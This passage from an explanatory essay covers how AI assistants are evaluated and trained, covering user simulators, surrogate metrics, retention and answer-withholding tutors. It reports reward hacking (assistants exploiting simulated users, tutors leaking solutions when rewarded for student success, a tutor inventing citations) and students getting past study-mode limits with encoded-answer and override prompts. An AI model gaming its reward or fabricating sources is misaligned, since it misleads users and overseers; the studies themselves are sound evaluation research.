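An average can also hide errors in opposite directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in four countries on 18 τ-bench tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts, it succeeded with only 39.0% of the Americans. Some of the first gap was inevitable, because the researchers chose those tasks for the agent's lack of success in simulation.

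The simulation matched some people better than others. Its success rates were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The causes of failure also differed, so a developer relying on the simulation could fix the wrong things. The agent was at fault in 49% of the failed simulated conversations that the researchers examined, but in only 24% of the failed conversations with people, where the customer was more often the source of the problem.

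Newer simulators are better but still far from human. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained UserLM-2.0 both to cover a task and to sound like a real user. By their criteria, 46.2% of its conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real conversations. On tasks with seven requirements, 12.6% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid. The test of naturalness was lenient, since a conversation passed if any one of three detectors classified it as human.

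A simulator can also produce believable individual conversations without capturing the variety among real users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap of this kind across 24 simulators in coding and writing. Pairing simulators with complementary habits was a first step toward closing it.

Zhou, Seshadri, Gul, Naous and their colleagues all kept the assistant fixed in their main comparisons. Their results show that simulation can give a wrong estimate of how good an assistant is, but not whether using it to compare assistants would lead to the wrong choice.

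### Why only random errors are harmless

Suppose a user wants a cover letter, and the assistant can either write a draft after one question or ask eight questions first. Say the first option is worth 6 out of 10 to real users and the second is worth 5, because the questions wear people out. These invented numbers illustrate how different errors in the simulation affect the choice.

The first kind of error is noise. If scores vary randomly between simulations with a standard deviation of 2, the eight questions will score higher about 36% of the time when each reply is simulated once. Averaging 25 simulations of each reply lowers this to about 4%, and with 100 it almost never happens.

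Running more simulations does not remove a bias that all the simulated users share, and it can make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. If every simulated user is too patient, the reply that asks eight questions might score 7 while the quick draft still scores 6, even though the draft is better for real users. A bias that raised both scores equally would not change their order, but extra patience raises the score of the eight questions more, because answering them takes patience. Simulated users who know too much cause a similar problem, because they can follow a confusing explanation that a real beginner could not.

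The third kind of error is one that the assistant learns to exploit. Suppose the assistant says of one draft in 1,000 that most people are delighted with it, and simulated users respond by saying they are satisfied. Such a conversation scores 9, although the draft is worth only 3 to a real person. Before training, this inflates the average score by 0.006 points, so a check of the simulator would probably miss it.

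Training then makes the remark more common because it scores 3 points higher than an ordinary draft. Under the idealized rule for RLHF, with β at 3, the odds of producing it grow by a factor of e^9, or about 8,100. This raises its share of replies from 0.1% to about 89%, so the simulator's rare mistake now affects most replies even though the simulator hasn't changed.

### What assistants learn from simulated users

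*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports this kind of exploitation in AI agents. An agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards than one trained with a more random user, but it became worse at the actual tasks. More varied simulated users reduced the problem, so some randomness can be useful.

Simulators can exploit a test in the same way. When Gul and colleagues rewarded a simulator for fooling a detector trained only once, it settled on a narrow range of message and conversation lengths that worked. Only 11.3% of its conversations passed the final test of naturalness, compared with 42.0% for a simulator that got no reward for naturalness. Retraining the detector every 25 steps raised the first simulator's pass rate to 71.8%.

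Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the choice of simulated user matters to real people. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model role-playing a user, with instructions adapted from CollabLLM. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages. The researchers then had 283 people write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. They also tested the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests.

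| Assistant trained with | Score with role-playing user (0–100) | Score with user trained on real messages (0–100) | Win rate over untrained assistant, WildBench | Win rate over untrained assistant, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated user | 68.5 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| User trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would see a 20-point gain from the first kind of training, but people had no clear preference between the resulting assistant and the untrained one. The developer would also see a tie between the two trained assistants, but people preferred the one trained with the more realistic user 57.3% of the time. Here, simulation failed to identify the assistant people liked better.

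Using a larger model to play the user brought no significant improvement. But a larger model trained on real users' messages raised the trained assistant's WildBench win rate over the untrained one to 75.0%. Training on real conversations therefore seems to improve the simulation in a way that using a more capable model alone does not.

These results do not invalidate CollabLLM's success with people. Suh and colleagues used a smaller assistant and rewarded it based on language models' ratings, without comparing finished work to a reference. Their participants also chose between replies on the spot, so the study measured which assistant people liked, not which one served them better later.

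### When an imperfect simulation still beats a rating

An inaccurate simulation can still be useful. It chooses correctly between two replies if its errors on them differ by less than the replies' real values do. A simulation whose errors the assistant can't influence may therefore be a better guide than an immediate rating, as it was in Liang and colleagues' shop.

CollabLLM has only part of this protection. The assistant can't change a reference solution, but its words affect the simulated user and the model that rates engagement. The protection is therefore strongest when something outside the conversation, such as a code test, determines the outcome, and weakest when the outcome is the simulated user's own satisfaction.

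Some researchers nevertheless use the simulated user's satisfaction as the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained this way met more items on a checklist than assistants trained on an external judge's scores, and training took less computing power. The checklist was separate from the reward, so the assistants had learned more than how to please the simulated user. However, the checklist would miss any fault that no one thought to include.

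Developers can limit the damage from a simulator's errors by starting each simulation from a real conversation and running it for only a few turns. Suh and colleagues point out, however, that a very short simulation may end before the benefit of a good question appears. They also suggest retraining the simulator on new human conversations as the assistant changes, although this requires some of the data collection that simulation was supposed to avoid.

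Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. In Dou and colleagues' study, a conversation with a person cost $5.33 for tutoring and $6.50 for documents, compared with about 10 cents for a simulated one. At those prices, a check with 200 real conversations would cost between $1,000 and $1,300.

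## How can results that arrive weeks or months later guide a product?

A developer who wants to know how students do on a June exam has to wait until June, and few companies can wait that long to choose between two versions of a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that typical experiments on such platforms last between three days and three months, while the results the companies care about take quarters or years to arrive. Companies therefore rely on surrogates, which are early measurements that help predict a later outcome.

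### Predicting the late outcome from early measures

A new version of a product may improve one early measure and worsen another. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine such measures into a single prediction of the late outcome. They need past records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and a short experiment that contains only the early measures. The method has three steps:

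1. In the past records, estimate the average late outcome for people with each combination of early measures and background characteristics. This estimate is the surrogate index.
2. Run the short experiment and use the index to predict each participant's late outcome.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who got the new version with the average for the control group.

In symbols:

index(s, x) = average of Y in the past records, among people with S = s and X = x

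Estimated effect = average index with the new version − average index in the control group

Y is the late outcome, S stands for the early measures, and X stands for characteristics that the product cannot change, such as last year's grades. If the index is a weighted sum, the estimate becomes simpler:

Estimated effect = w₁ × (effect on measure 1) + w₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

The weights come from a regression on the past records, so nobody has to decide by intuition how much a quiz point is worth.

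The estimate equals the true average effect under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means the people who get the new version don't differ in some hidden way from those who don't, which random assignment ensures. Surrogacy means the new version affects the late outcome only through the early measures, so two people with the same early measures and background have the same expected outcome whichever version they used. Comparability means the early measures predict the late outcome the same way in the past records as in the experiment. The short experiment can't test surrogacy or comparability, because its participants don't have a late outcome yet.

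Athey and colleagues checked the method against a job-training program from 1980s California, where a randomized trial had followed people for nine years. In Riverside, the program raised average employment over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's later data, built the index from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites, and used it to predict the nine-year effect from Riverside's first year and a half. They got 6.1 points. The program's benefits faded over time, so assuming that the early effect on employment would continue gave too high an estimate, 11.7 points.

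Predictions were worse with less early data. An index built from only the first three months predicted an effect of 1.1 points. Even among people with the same early measures over nine months, those in the program had different long-term outcomes from those in the control group, so surrogacy did not hold. This was also a favorable case for the method, since the early measures (employment, earnings and welfare payments) were closely related to the outcome.

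Businesses have also used the index for revenue. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), predictions made after one month were indistinguishable from the effects researchers later found in 18 months of revenue. Targeting people based on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

### When the early measure goes up and the outcome goes down

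Suppose a company wants its study assistant to raise scores on a final exam five months away. After two weeks, the company has students' scores on homework and on a short unaided quiz. In records from before the assistant existed, each extra homework point predicts 0.3 more exam points, and each extra quiz point predicts 0.5 more. The company tests two new versions of the assistant against the current one.

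| New version | Effect on homework | Effect on quiz | Predicted effect on exam | True effect on exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives hints | +2 | +4 | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| Gives full answers | +15 | −2 | +3.5 | −1.0 |

The company would choose the version that gives full answers, and its students would do worse. Homework scores used to predict exam scores because students had to practice to do well on homework. Students who copy their answers get the points without practicing, so the 15-point gain doesn't raise their exam scores. Surrogacy fails because the new version also changes how much students practice, which neither measure records.

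An index based on the quiz alone would have ranked the versions correctly. Athey and colleagues generally favor using several measures, since each may capture a different route to the outcome. In their example, a company uses clicks on an ad to predict purchases, which works for informative ads but not for clickbait, because clickbait attracts people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website would reduce the error, because people tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly. In the invented example, time spent on homework could serve the same purpose.

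Past records can also mislead when nobody copies anything. Students who use an app often may do well because they are keen, so making other students use it more may not help them. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on Pandora, a music service, in which researchers tried to estimate the long-term effects of advertising from ordinary usage data. Even with elaborate statistical controls, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

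The workshop participants therefore preferred to learn the weights from past experiments, in which random assignment had changed the early measures. But this requires at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and few companies have enough. The past experiments also have to resemble the new one, because an index built from experiments on notifications could be very misleading about a change in ranking.

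Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. One participant described a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but the notification hasn't given anyone a better reason to use the product on day 60.

### What search, video and music companies found

Short tests usually lead to the same decision as longer ones. In 200 Netflix experiments that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months 95% of the time. The participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the metric the company ultimately cares about. However, companies tend to stop experiments with very good or very bad early results, so the long experiments they can learn from are not a representative sample.

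The exceptions are especially relevant to assistants because many involve content quality. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking that a random group of users saw. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and they saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group. Users could similarly enjoy an assistant's flattery for a month and be tired of it after a year, although neither experiment tested that.

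Users can also learn to ignore something, which takes time to show up in the data. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that when Google's search pages showed irrelevant ads or ads with poor landing pages, people became less likely to click on any ads in the future. They built a model to predict this change from measures available in a short test, and Google used the findings when it cut the amount of advertising on its mobile search pages by 50%. A short test alone would have counted the clicks lost by showing fewer ads but missed most of the recovery in users' attention.

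A rough calculation shows how much a short test can miss. According to the workshop participants, a change in social media ranking takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect builds up along a simple exponential curve, as Google found for ads, then the share visible after t days is:

1 − 2^(−t/30)

A one-week test would show about 15% of the eventual effect, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%. The direction of the effect would be right, but a small harm could easily be indistinguishable from noise.

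Spotify has tried to act on long-term value before it can fully measure it. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) describes a system that estimates how much people will listen to a podcast over the long term and revises the estimate as listening data come in. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), Spotify tested prototypes that chose recommendations by their chance of starting a lasting habit. The prototypes took little engineering effort, and people's habitual listening to the recommended podcasts rose greatly.

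In nearly all these cases, the long-term outcome was activity, revenue or listening, all of which benefit the company. The studies show that companies can aim at an outcome months away, but not that users were better off. Platforms could instead survey people on whether their time was well spent, but an answer given right after watching a video is still momentary approval.

### Is a user who comes back a user who benefits?

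Chai, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, tried to increase retention directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines day-30 retention as the share of users who are active on the 30th day after their first conversation. Waiting 30 days for every training signal was impractical, so the company used two signals from the chat, which were whether the user kept talking and whether they pressed a button to get a different reply.

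Chai trained small reward models to predict these reactions. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. Separate groups of new users got different reward models for 30 days, and another group got none. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| The reward model favored replies after which users | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
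|---|---|---|
| Kept talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Did not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version whose replies lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so a team that judged by conversation length would have picked the wrong one even for the company's own purposes. None of these numbers measures whether users felt less lonely, slept enough or gained anything from their conversations. In *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Chai acknowledged that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", but the measure it added, time spent in the app, doesn't show whether users benefited either.

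OpenAI's argument that people come back to what is useful is partly right. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, users put more effort into rewording their searches but gradually lost confidence and returned less often. Because rewording adds searches, a simple count of searches would have made the worse results look like an improvement, but the drop in return visits revealed the problem.

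But people can usually tell whether a search engine found the page they wanted. It is harder for them to tell whether an assistant has taught them something, and if it has, they may not need to come back. Suppose 1,000 students use an assistant to learn fractions (the numbers are again invented). Version A teaches 500 of them so well that they need no more help, and 60% of the other 500 (300 students) return the next month. Version B teaches only 100 that well, and 50% of the other 900 (450 students) return. Version B has higher retention, even though version A taught more students and kept a larger share of those who still needed help.

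Dependence also raises retention. A student who stops practicing may need the assistant more each month, and each visit then counts as evidence that the assistant is useful. Low retention doesn't show success either, because people also leave products that bore or fail them. To tell these cases apart, a company has to find out how well people manage without the product, including those who have stopped using it.

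### OpenAI's attempt to measure learning

For education, OpenAI has proposed looking at more than usage. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) introduced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite in March 2026. The company developed it with the University of Tartu in Estonia and the SCALE Initiative, a research group at Stanford. OpenAI's earlier trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides learners instead of answering at once, had looked at exam scores after brief study sessions, and the company wanted to know whether any gains would last. The suite has five components:

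- System instructions tell the model how to teach, and developers can rewrite them to suit a particular approach.
- Learning interaction classifiers find moments in anonymized chats when someone is learning, and label features such as engagement and the correction of errors.
- Learning quality graders score those moments on whether the learner reached the goal and whether the assistant taught well.
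- Longitudinal learning graders follow the same learner's chats over time and look for changes in persistence, engagement and study strategies.
- Standardized tests, designed by third parties and taken through ChatGPT before, during and after a period of access, measure abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory.

The classifiers and graders assess only what happens in the chat, so their scores are surrogates for long-term outcomes. A student who perseveres with ChatGPT for an hour may still give up quickly when working alone. The standardized tests come closer to measuring a long-term outcome, and the suite can also include exam scores and classroom observations where schools provide them. Researchers could then check whether the graders' scores predict exam results. OpenAI intends to use the suite to improve its models, so if the scores are poor predictors, the models could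 learn to produce chats that look educational without helping students learn.

OpenAI announced the suite while still validating it, and planned to release it to schools and universities later. The work includes a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months, which is far longer than most experiments with AI tutors but may still be too short for some effects to appear.

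### What a short study would have missed

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. In a June 2025 survey, the students reported when they had started using generative AI, and the paper compares their scores before and after the month they started. The students chose their own tools, mostly general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The effects below are percentages of the average score among students who had not started using AI.

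| Outcome | Average effect, including recent starters | Full effect | Time to reach full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +11% | +18% | About 6 months |
| Monthly exams without AI | −13% | −20% | About 6 months |
| High school entrance exam | −7% | −24% | About 2 years |
| College entrance exam | −7% | −18% | About 2 years |

Students also finished each homework assignment faster, in about 45 minutes instead of 64. The effect on exams was small in the first month, so a four-week trial would have found better, faster homework and little sign of harm. The damage took longer to appear in the entrance exams because they cover several years of material. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of that material before then.

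Homework scores also stopped working as a surrogate for exam scores, much as in the invented example. Higher homework scores went with higher exam scores among students who did not use AI, but with lower exam scores among AI users whose homework scores were above average. An index built on records from before 2022 would have predicted that AI was helping these AI users.

Retention would have been misleading too, because the students who reported using AI the most also lost the most on monthly exams. Those who reported five hours or more a week lost about 30%, while those who reported an hour or less lost about 5%.

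### Did AI cause the losses?

Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the causal claim depends on a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (change in scores among students who started using AI) − (change over the same months among students who never did)

This removes fixed differences between the groups, such as ability, and anything that affects both groups equally, such as a hard exam. It gives the true effect if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. The evidence for this is good for monthly exams, where the groups' scores differed by only about 0.2% in the ten months before the first group started using AI. The loss was similar, at about 23%, on county-wide exams, which teachers could not adapt to their own classes.

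Something else might still have changed in the month students turned to AI and caused their scores to fall. A student who loses interest in school, for example, might start copying homework from a chatbot but would have done worse on exams anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that large drops in scores are rare among students who don't use AI. Only five students who were not using AI saw their average scores fall by more than 20% over six months, even though few students used AI early in the study. Loss of interest could still explain some of the decline, but probably not most of it.

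The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The monthly exam loss equals 1.4 SD of students' average scores across subjects. Averaging makes scores less spread out, which inflates that figure, but the loss in mathematics alone was 0.84 SD, enough to move a median student to about the 20th percentile. Liu and colleagues' short randomized trials found smaller losses, of 0.20 to 0.45 SD. The students reported their starting dates from memory, although teachers had told them to check their account registration dates. Because about 80% had started by June 2025, the comparison group was an unusual minority.

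The evidence for causation is weaker for the entrance exams. Each student takes them only once or twice, so the researchers could not check whether the groups' scores had followed the same trend beforehand. However, the harm was greatest in the same subjects on both kinds of exam, which supports a causal reading. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) also reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on math problems and the knowledge they gained.

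The study gives only limited evidence about what a better product would do. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI, which suggests they were copying answers. Users who spent as long on homework as students without AI got similar exam scores. But they had chosen to work that way, perhaps because their parents were watching, so a product that slowed everyone down might not have the same effect.

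### The price in participants and time

A randomized trial would settle more of these questions, but small long-term effects take many people to detect. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group, and detecting d = 0.05 takes about 6,400. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. So if only half of the students offered a tool use it, and the others get no benefit, the intent-to-treat effect is half as large and the trial needs four times as many students.

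Schools often have to give a tool to a whole class at once. Classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar scores, so 50 students in one class provide less information than 50 students from different classes. The required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. The Chinese classes had 50 to 60 students. With 50 students per class and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the factor is 5.9. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD would then take about 2,360 students, or 48 classes, in each group. Detecting 0.05 SD would take nearly 38,000 students in each group, more than the whole Chinese study included.

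If OpenAI's partners randomized 20,000 Estonian students individually into two equal groups, they could detect an effect as small as about 0.04 SD. If they randomized whole classes of 25 instead, with the same ρ, they could detect one of about 0.07 SD. Either design could detect a loss far smaller than the one in China, if the loss appeared within a few months.

A surrogate index can reduce the number of people a trial needs. In the job-training test, it cut the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, by 35% compared with waiting for the actual outcome. An ordinary trial would need about 2.4 times as many people to match that precision. The gain comes from ignoring variation in the outcome that the early measures don't predict. It is useful only if the index's assumptions hold, because otherwise the estimate is precise but wrong.

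Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least a few long experiments to check whether decisions based on early measures would have been right. But products and their users change during a long experiment. In the Chinese data, the exam loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers had adapted. By the time a two-year trial ends, the developer will probably have replaced the tested version, so the trial is most useful for showing which early measures to trust when testing the next version.

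## How do study modes get an assistant to hold back answers?

A developer who can't wait for exam results can instead start from the teaching principle that students learn more when they do the thinking themselves. Answer-withholding tutors apply this principle by delaying or refusing the full answer. Some are separate products, and others are study modes like ChatGPT's, which guide students with questions and hints.

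Withholding answers is difficult for a model trained to be helpful. As Pisan (2026) points out in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, the model can easily produce the answer, the student knows it can, and a frustrated student will ask for it directly. Developers have tried methods ranging from a page of instructions to separate software that checks the tutor's replies.

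### Written instructions

ChatGPT's study mode began in July 2025 as ordinary ChatGPT with extra instructions. Developers place such instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation, where they influence every reply. OpenAI wrote study mode's instructions with teachers, scientists and education experts, according to its *Introducing study mode* (2025).

Willison's blog post on the launch, *OpenAI* (2025), quotes part of the study mode instructions, which ChatGPT revealed on request. They tell the model to ask about the student's goals and grade level, and to aim its explanations at a 10th grader if the student doesn't say. The model should move in small steps and check after a hard part that the student can restate or use the idea. The most important rule, written in capital letters, is that the model must not do the user's work for them.

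OpenAI started with instructions for study mode because it could change them quickly in response to feedback. It accepted that the mode would behave inconsistently and planned to train the behavior into its main models later. In late 2026, OpenAI still warned on its help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

In April 2025, Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude that also responds to problems with guiding questions. Khanmigo, a tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, relies on carefully written prompts too, as Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. Khanmigo is a separate product, so a student who wants a quick answer has to open another chatbot.

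A student can turn off ChatGPT's study mode just by deleting the Study label from the message box. At launch, parents could not lock the mode on, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*. Some institutions that use ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, can now require study mode, and their students then don't see a switch to turn it off. But the requirement doesn't cover Projects or GPTs (customized versions of ChatGPT).

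ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, does not use study mode by default, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes two features that steer teenagers toward study mode. A homework reminder appears when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, and Study Hours turn the mode on for new chats at times the teenager or a parent chooses.

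Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people's use of technology, found both the mode and the schedule easy to get around. Its testers could leave parent-set Study Hours by deleting the "@study" prefix, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). Even in study mode, they often saw a pop-up with an option to show the answer, according to Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026).

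OpenAI replied that it had designed study mode with experts and teenagers to give students agency in their learning. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, whom OpenAI had quoted praising the mode at launch, said the button made it easy to get homework answers. Because students can leave the mode so easily, it depends on their wanting to stay in it.

### Training a model to teach

Instructions can also fail while a student stays in the mode, because they compete with the model's training to answer questions. For LearnLM, Google changed the training instead. It used a mixture of synthetic and human-collected data, according to *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025).

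Google trained LearnLM to follow instructions about teaching instead of building in one teaching style, so that a teacher or developer could ask for a different style without retraining the model. Google has since built LearnLM into its Gemini models, which power Gemini's study mode, Guided Learning.

Pisan reports that expert raters preferred LearnLM's tutoring to that of strong general models. Experts can recognize good teaching better than students can, but their ratings still reflect momentary approval.

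### Rewarding the tutor when the student succeeds

Researchers have also rewarded tutors for what the student does next. Scarlatos and colleagues did this one reply at a time, with a model of the student because they did not have access to enough real ones. At each point in a tutoring conversation, they collected possible replies from human tutors and three language models, and scored each reply:

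score = w × y + (1 − w) × r

Here y is the student model's estimate of the chance that the student's next message will be correct, and r is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching from 0 to 1. The rating took into account whether the reply was accurate, identified the student's mistake and withheld the final answer. The weight w was normally 0.5. If two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, the researchers paired the replies for DPO, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred reply.

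In one conversation, a student is working on a problem about a shopkeeper who buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. The student has mistaken the $60 in sales for profit. GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor only asked what $50 divided by 2 was. The student model's estimated chance of a correct response was 59% after GPT-4o's reply and 84% after the trained tutor's. Both replies got 10 out of 10 for teaching, so their scores would be about 0.80 and 0.92, far enough apart to form a pair.

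This example also shows two weaknesses of the score. A student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding profit, so the first term rewards easy questions. GPT-4o also gave its own reply full marks for teaching, although it had supplied half the solution.

The trained tutor, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had an average predicted success rate of 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. It was no better at withholding the final answer than GPT-4o, which followed written instructions and also withheld it in 99% of its replies. The improvement came mainly from setting smaller, more concrete tasks. Two university students also ranked the trained tutor's replies highest, but they barely agreed on which replies would lead to a correct response.

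Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded whole conversations. Their tutor, based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, talked with a simulated student about a math problem for up to 16 messages. The student then attempted the problem several times, and other AI judgments determined whether the tutor had leaked the answer or been unhelpful:

reward = share of attempts that were correct − λ × (1 if any judgment was negative, otherwise 0)

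The penalty λ determines whether the assistant earns more reward by leaking the answer or by giving hints. Suppose the student always succeeds after hearing the answer, but only 60% of the time after hints. With no penalty, leaking earns 1 and hinting earns 0.6 on average. With a penalty of 0.75, leaking earns 0.25 if the judges catch it, which is less than hinting earns.

For each training problem, the tutor held eight separate conversations. The training method compared their rewards and made the tutor's messages in the conversations with higher rewards more likely. The researchers trained the tutor on 10,000 problems and tested it on 500 others, using a different model to check for leaks in the test.

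| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Rewarding success alone produced a tutor that gave away nearly every solution. Penalizing leaks greatly reduced this, but unevenly. The tutor trained with λ = 1 leaked more often (18.4%) than the one trained with λ = 0.75. When λ is 1 or more, a leak the judges catch can't raise the tutor's total reward, because the success rate can't exceed 1. The remaining leaks may therefore be ones the judges missed, or habits training had not yet removed.

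The same model did less well when it was trained to imitate conversations that the judges had accepted. It leaked the answer in 36.0% of conversations, and its score on a math test fell from 75.4 to 66.0. A version trained with reinforcement learning and a strict penalty scored 73.6 on that test.

LearnLM almost never leaked the answer, but the simulated student improved little. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may hold back too much when students need direct guidance. But the simulated student could still see the conversation when it attempted the problem, so the success rate partly measures how much of the solution the tutor supplied. The result doesn't show that a real student would learn less from LearnLM. Neither team tested its tutor with real students, and both say that later work should measure learning after the conversation ends.

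### Enforcing limits from outside

A trained AI tutor can still give in when a student keeps asking for the answer. In a tutor for two undergraduate programming courses at the University of Washington Bothell, Pisan therefore put the limits on help outside the model that writes the replies. The limits use an eight-level help ladder, from H0 (encouragement only) to H7 (the full solution).

The table adapts the ladder to a student who has written 2/3 + 1/4 = 3/7, adding the tops and the bottoms separately.

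| Rung | Help allowed | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Encouragement | You've made a start. Take another look at it. |
| H1 | Restating the problem | You need one fraction that equals two thirds and one quarter together. |
| H2 | Pointing to the idea | Look at your notes on common denominators. |
| H3 | A question about the next step | Which number can you divide by both 3 and 4? |
| H4 | The method in words | Give both fractions the same denominator, then add only the numerators. |
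| H5 | A different problem, worked out | 1/2 + 1/5 = 5/10 + 2/10 = 7/10. Now try yours. |
| H6 | The solution with gaps | 2/3 = ?/12 and 1/4 = ?/12, so the sum is ?/12. |
| H7 | The full solution | 8/12 + 3/12 = 11/12. |

For each message, ordinary code sets the highest rung the tutor may use, based on records such as which skills the student has mastered and whether an exam is in progress. Students with lower mastery can get more help, while stronger students have to struggle longer. The code never reads the student's messages, so a student can't raise the limit by arguing for more help. H7 is available only if the instructor turns it on.

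The tutor then writes a reply within that limit, and a filter removes any solution code it recognizes. The filter also checks for disguised code, because students had prompted the model to give the answer in an encoded form. It can still miss a solution that the tutor splits into pieces, describes in prose or writes in another programming language.

A second language model judges risky replies. It receives the limit, the draft and the course material the tutor used, but not the student's message, so the student can't manipulate it directly. If the draft gives too much help, the tutor rewrites it once. If the new version still contains forbidden code, the student gets a standard pointer instead. Pisan prefers rewriting to refusing, because students who meet too many refusals may go back to an ordinary chatbot.

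The system failed its first tests, which used about two dozen scripted messages from simulated students. Some were honestly stuck, while others demanded code, claimed that a teaching assistant had given permission, or tried to override the tutor's instructions. The judge sent back 43% of the replies to honest students for rewriting. Under pressure, about 77% of replies stayed within the limit. The initial figure was only 54% because the model checking the replies had not received the course material and had marked legitimate citations as unsupported.

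The tutor had stopped giving complete solutions but still gave fragments, such as the first line of a function or a template with blanks, until a stricter filter removed them. The limit on help was also too low for students who showed their own faulty code, because the system treated them as strong students who needed less help. Pisan raised their limit to H4, which allows a description of the method but no code.

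After these changes, 96% of replies stayed within the limit under pressure, but the judge still sent back 43% of the replies to honest students for rewriting. Pisan then had the judge record its reasons. In most of these cases, the tutor had invented a citation, because its instructions required course material for every claim about the course, even when it had found none. The new rule was to cite only material it had found.

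In the subtlest form of over-helping, the tutor gave no code but told a student that they had written "less than or equal" where they needed "less than", which left nothing to work out. Saying "you added the denominators" in the fraction problem would have a similar effect. Pisan changed the instructions for the lower rungs so that the tutor points to the area and asks one question without naming the mistake.

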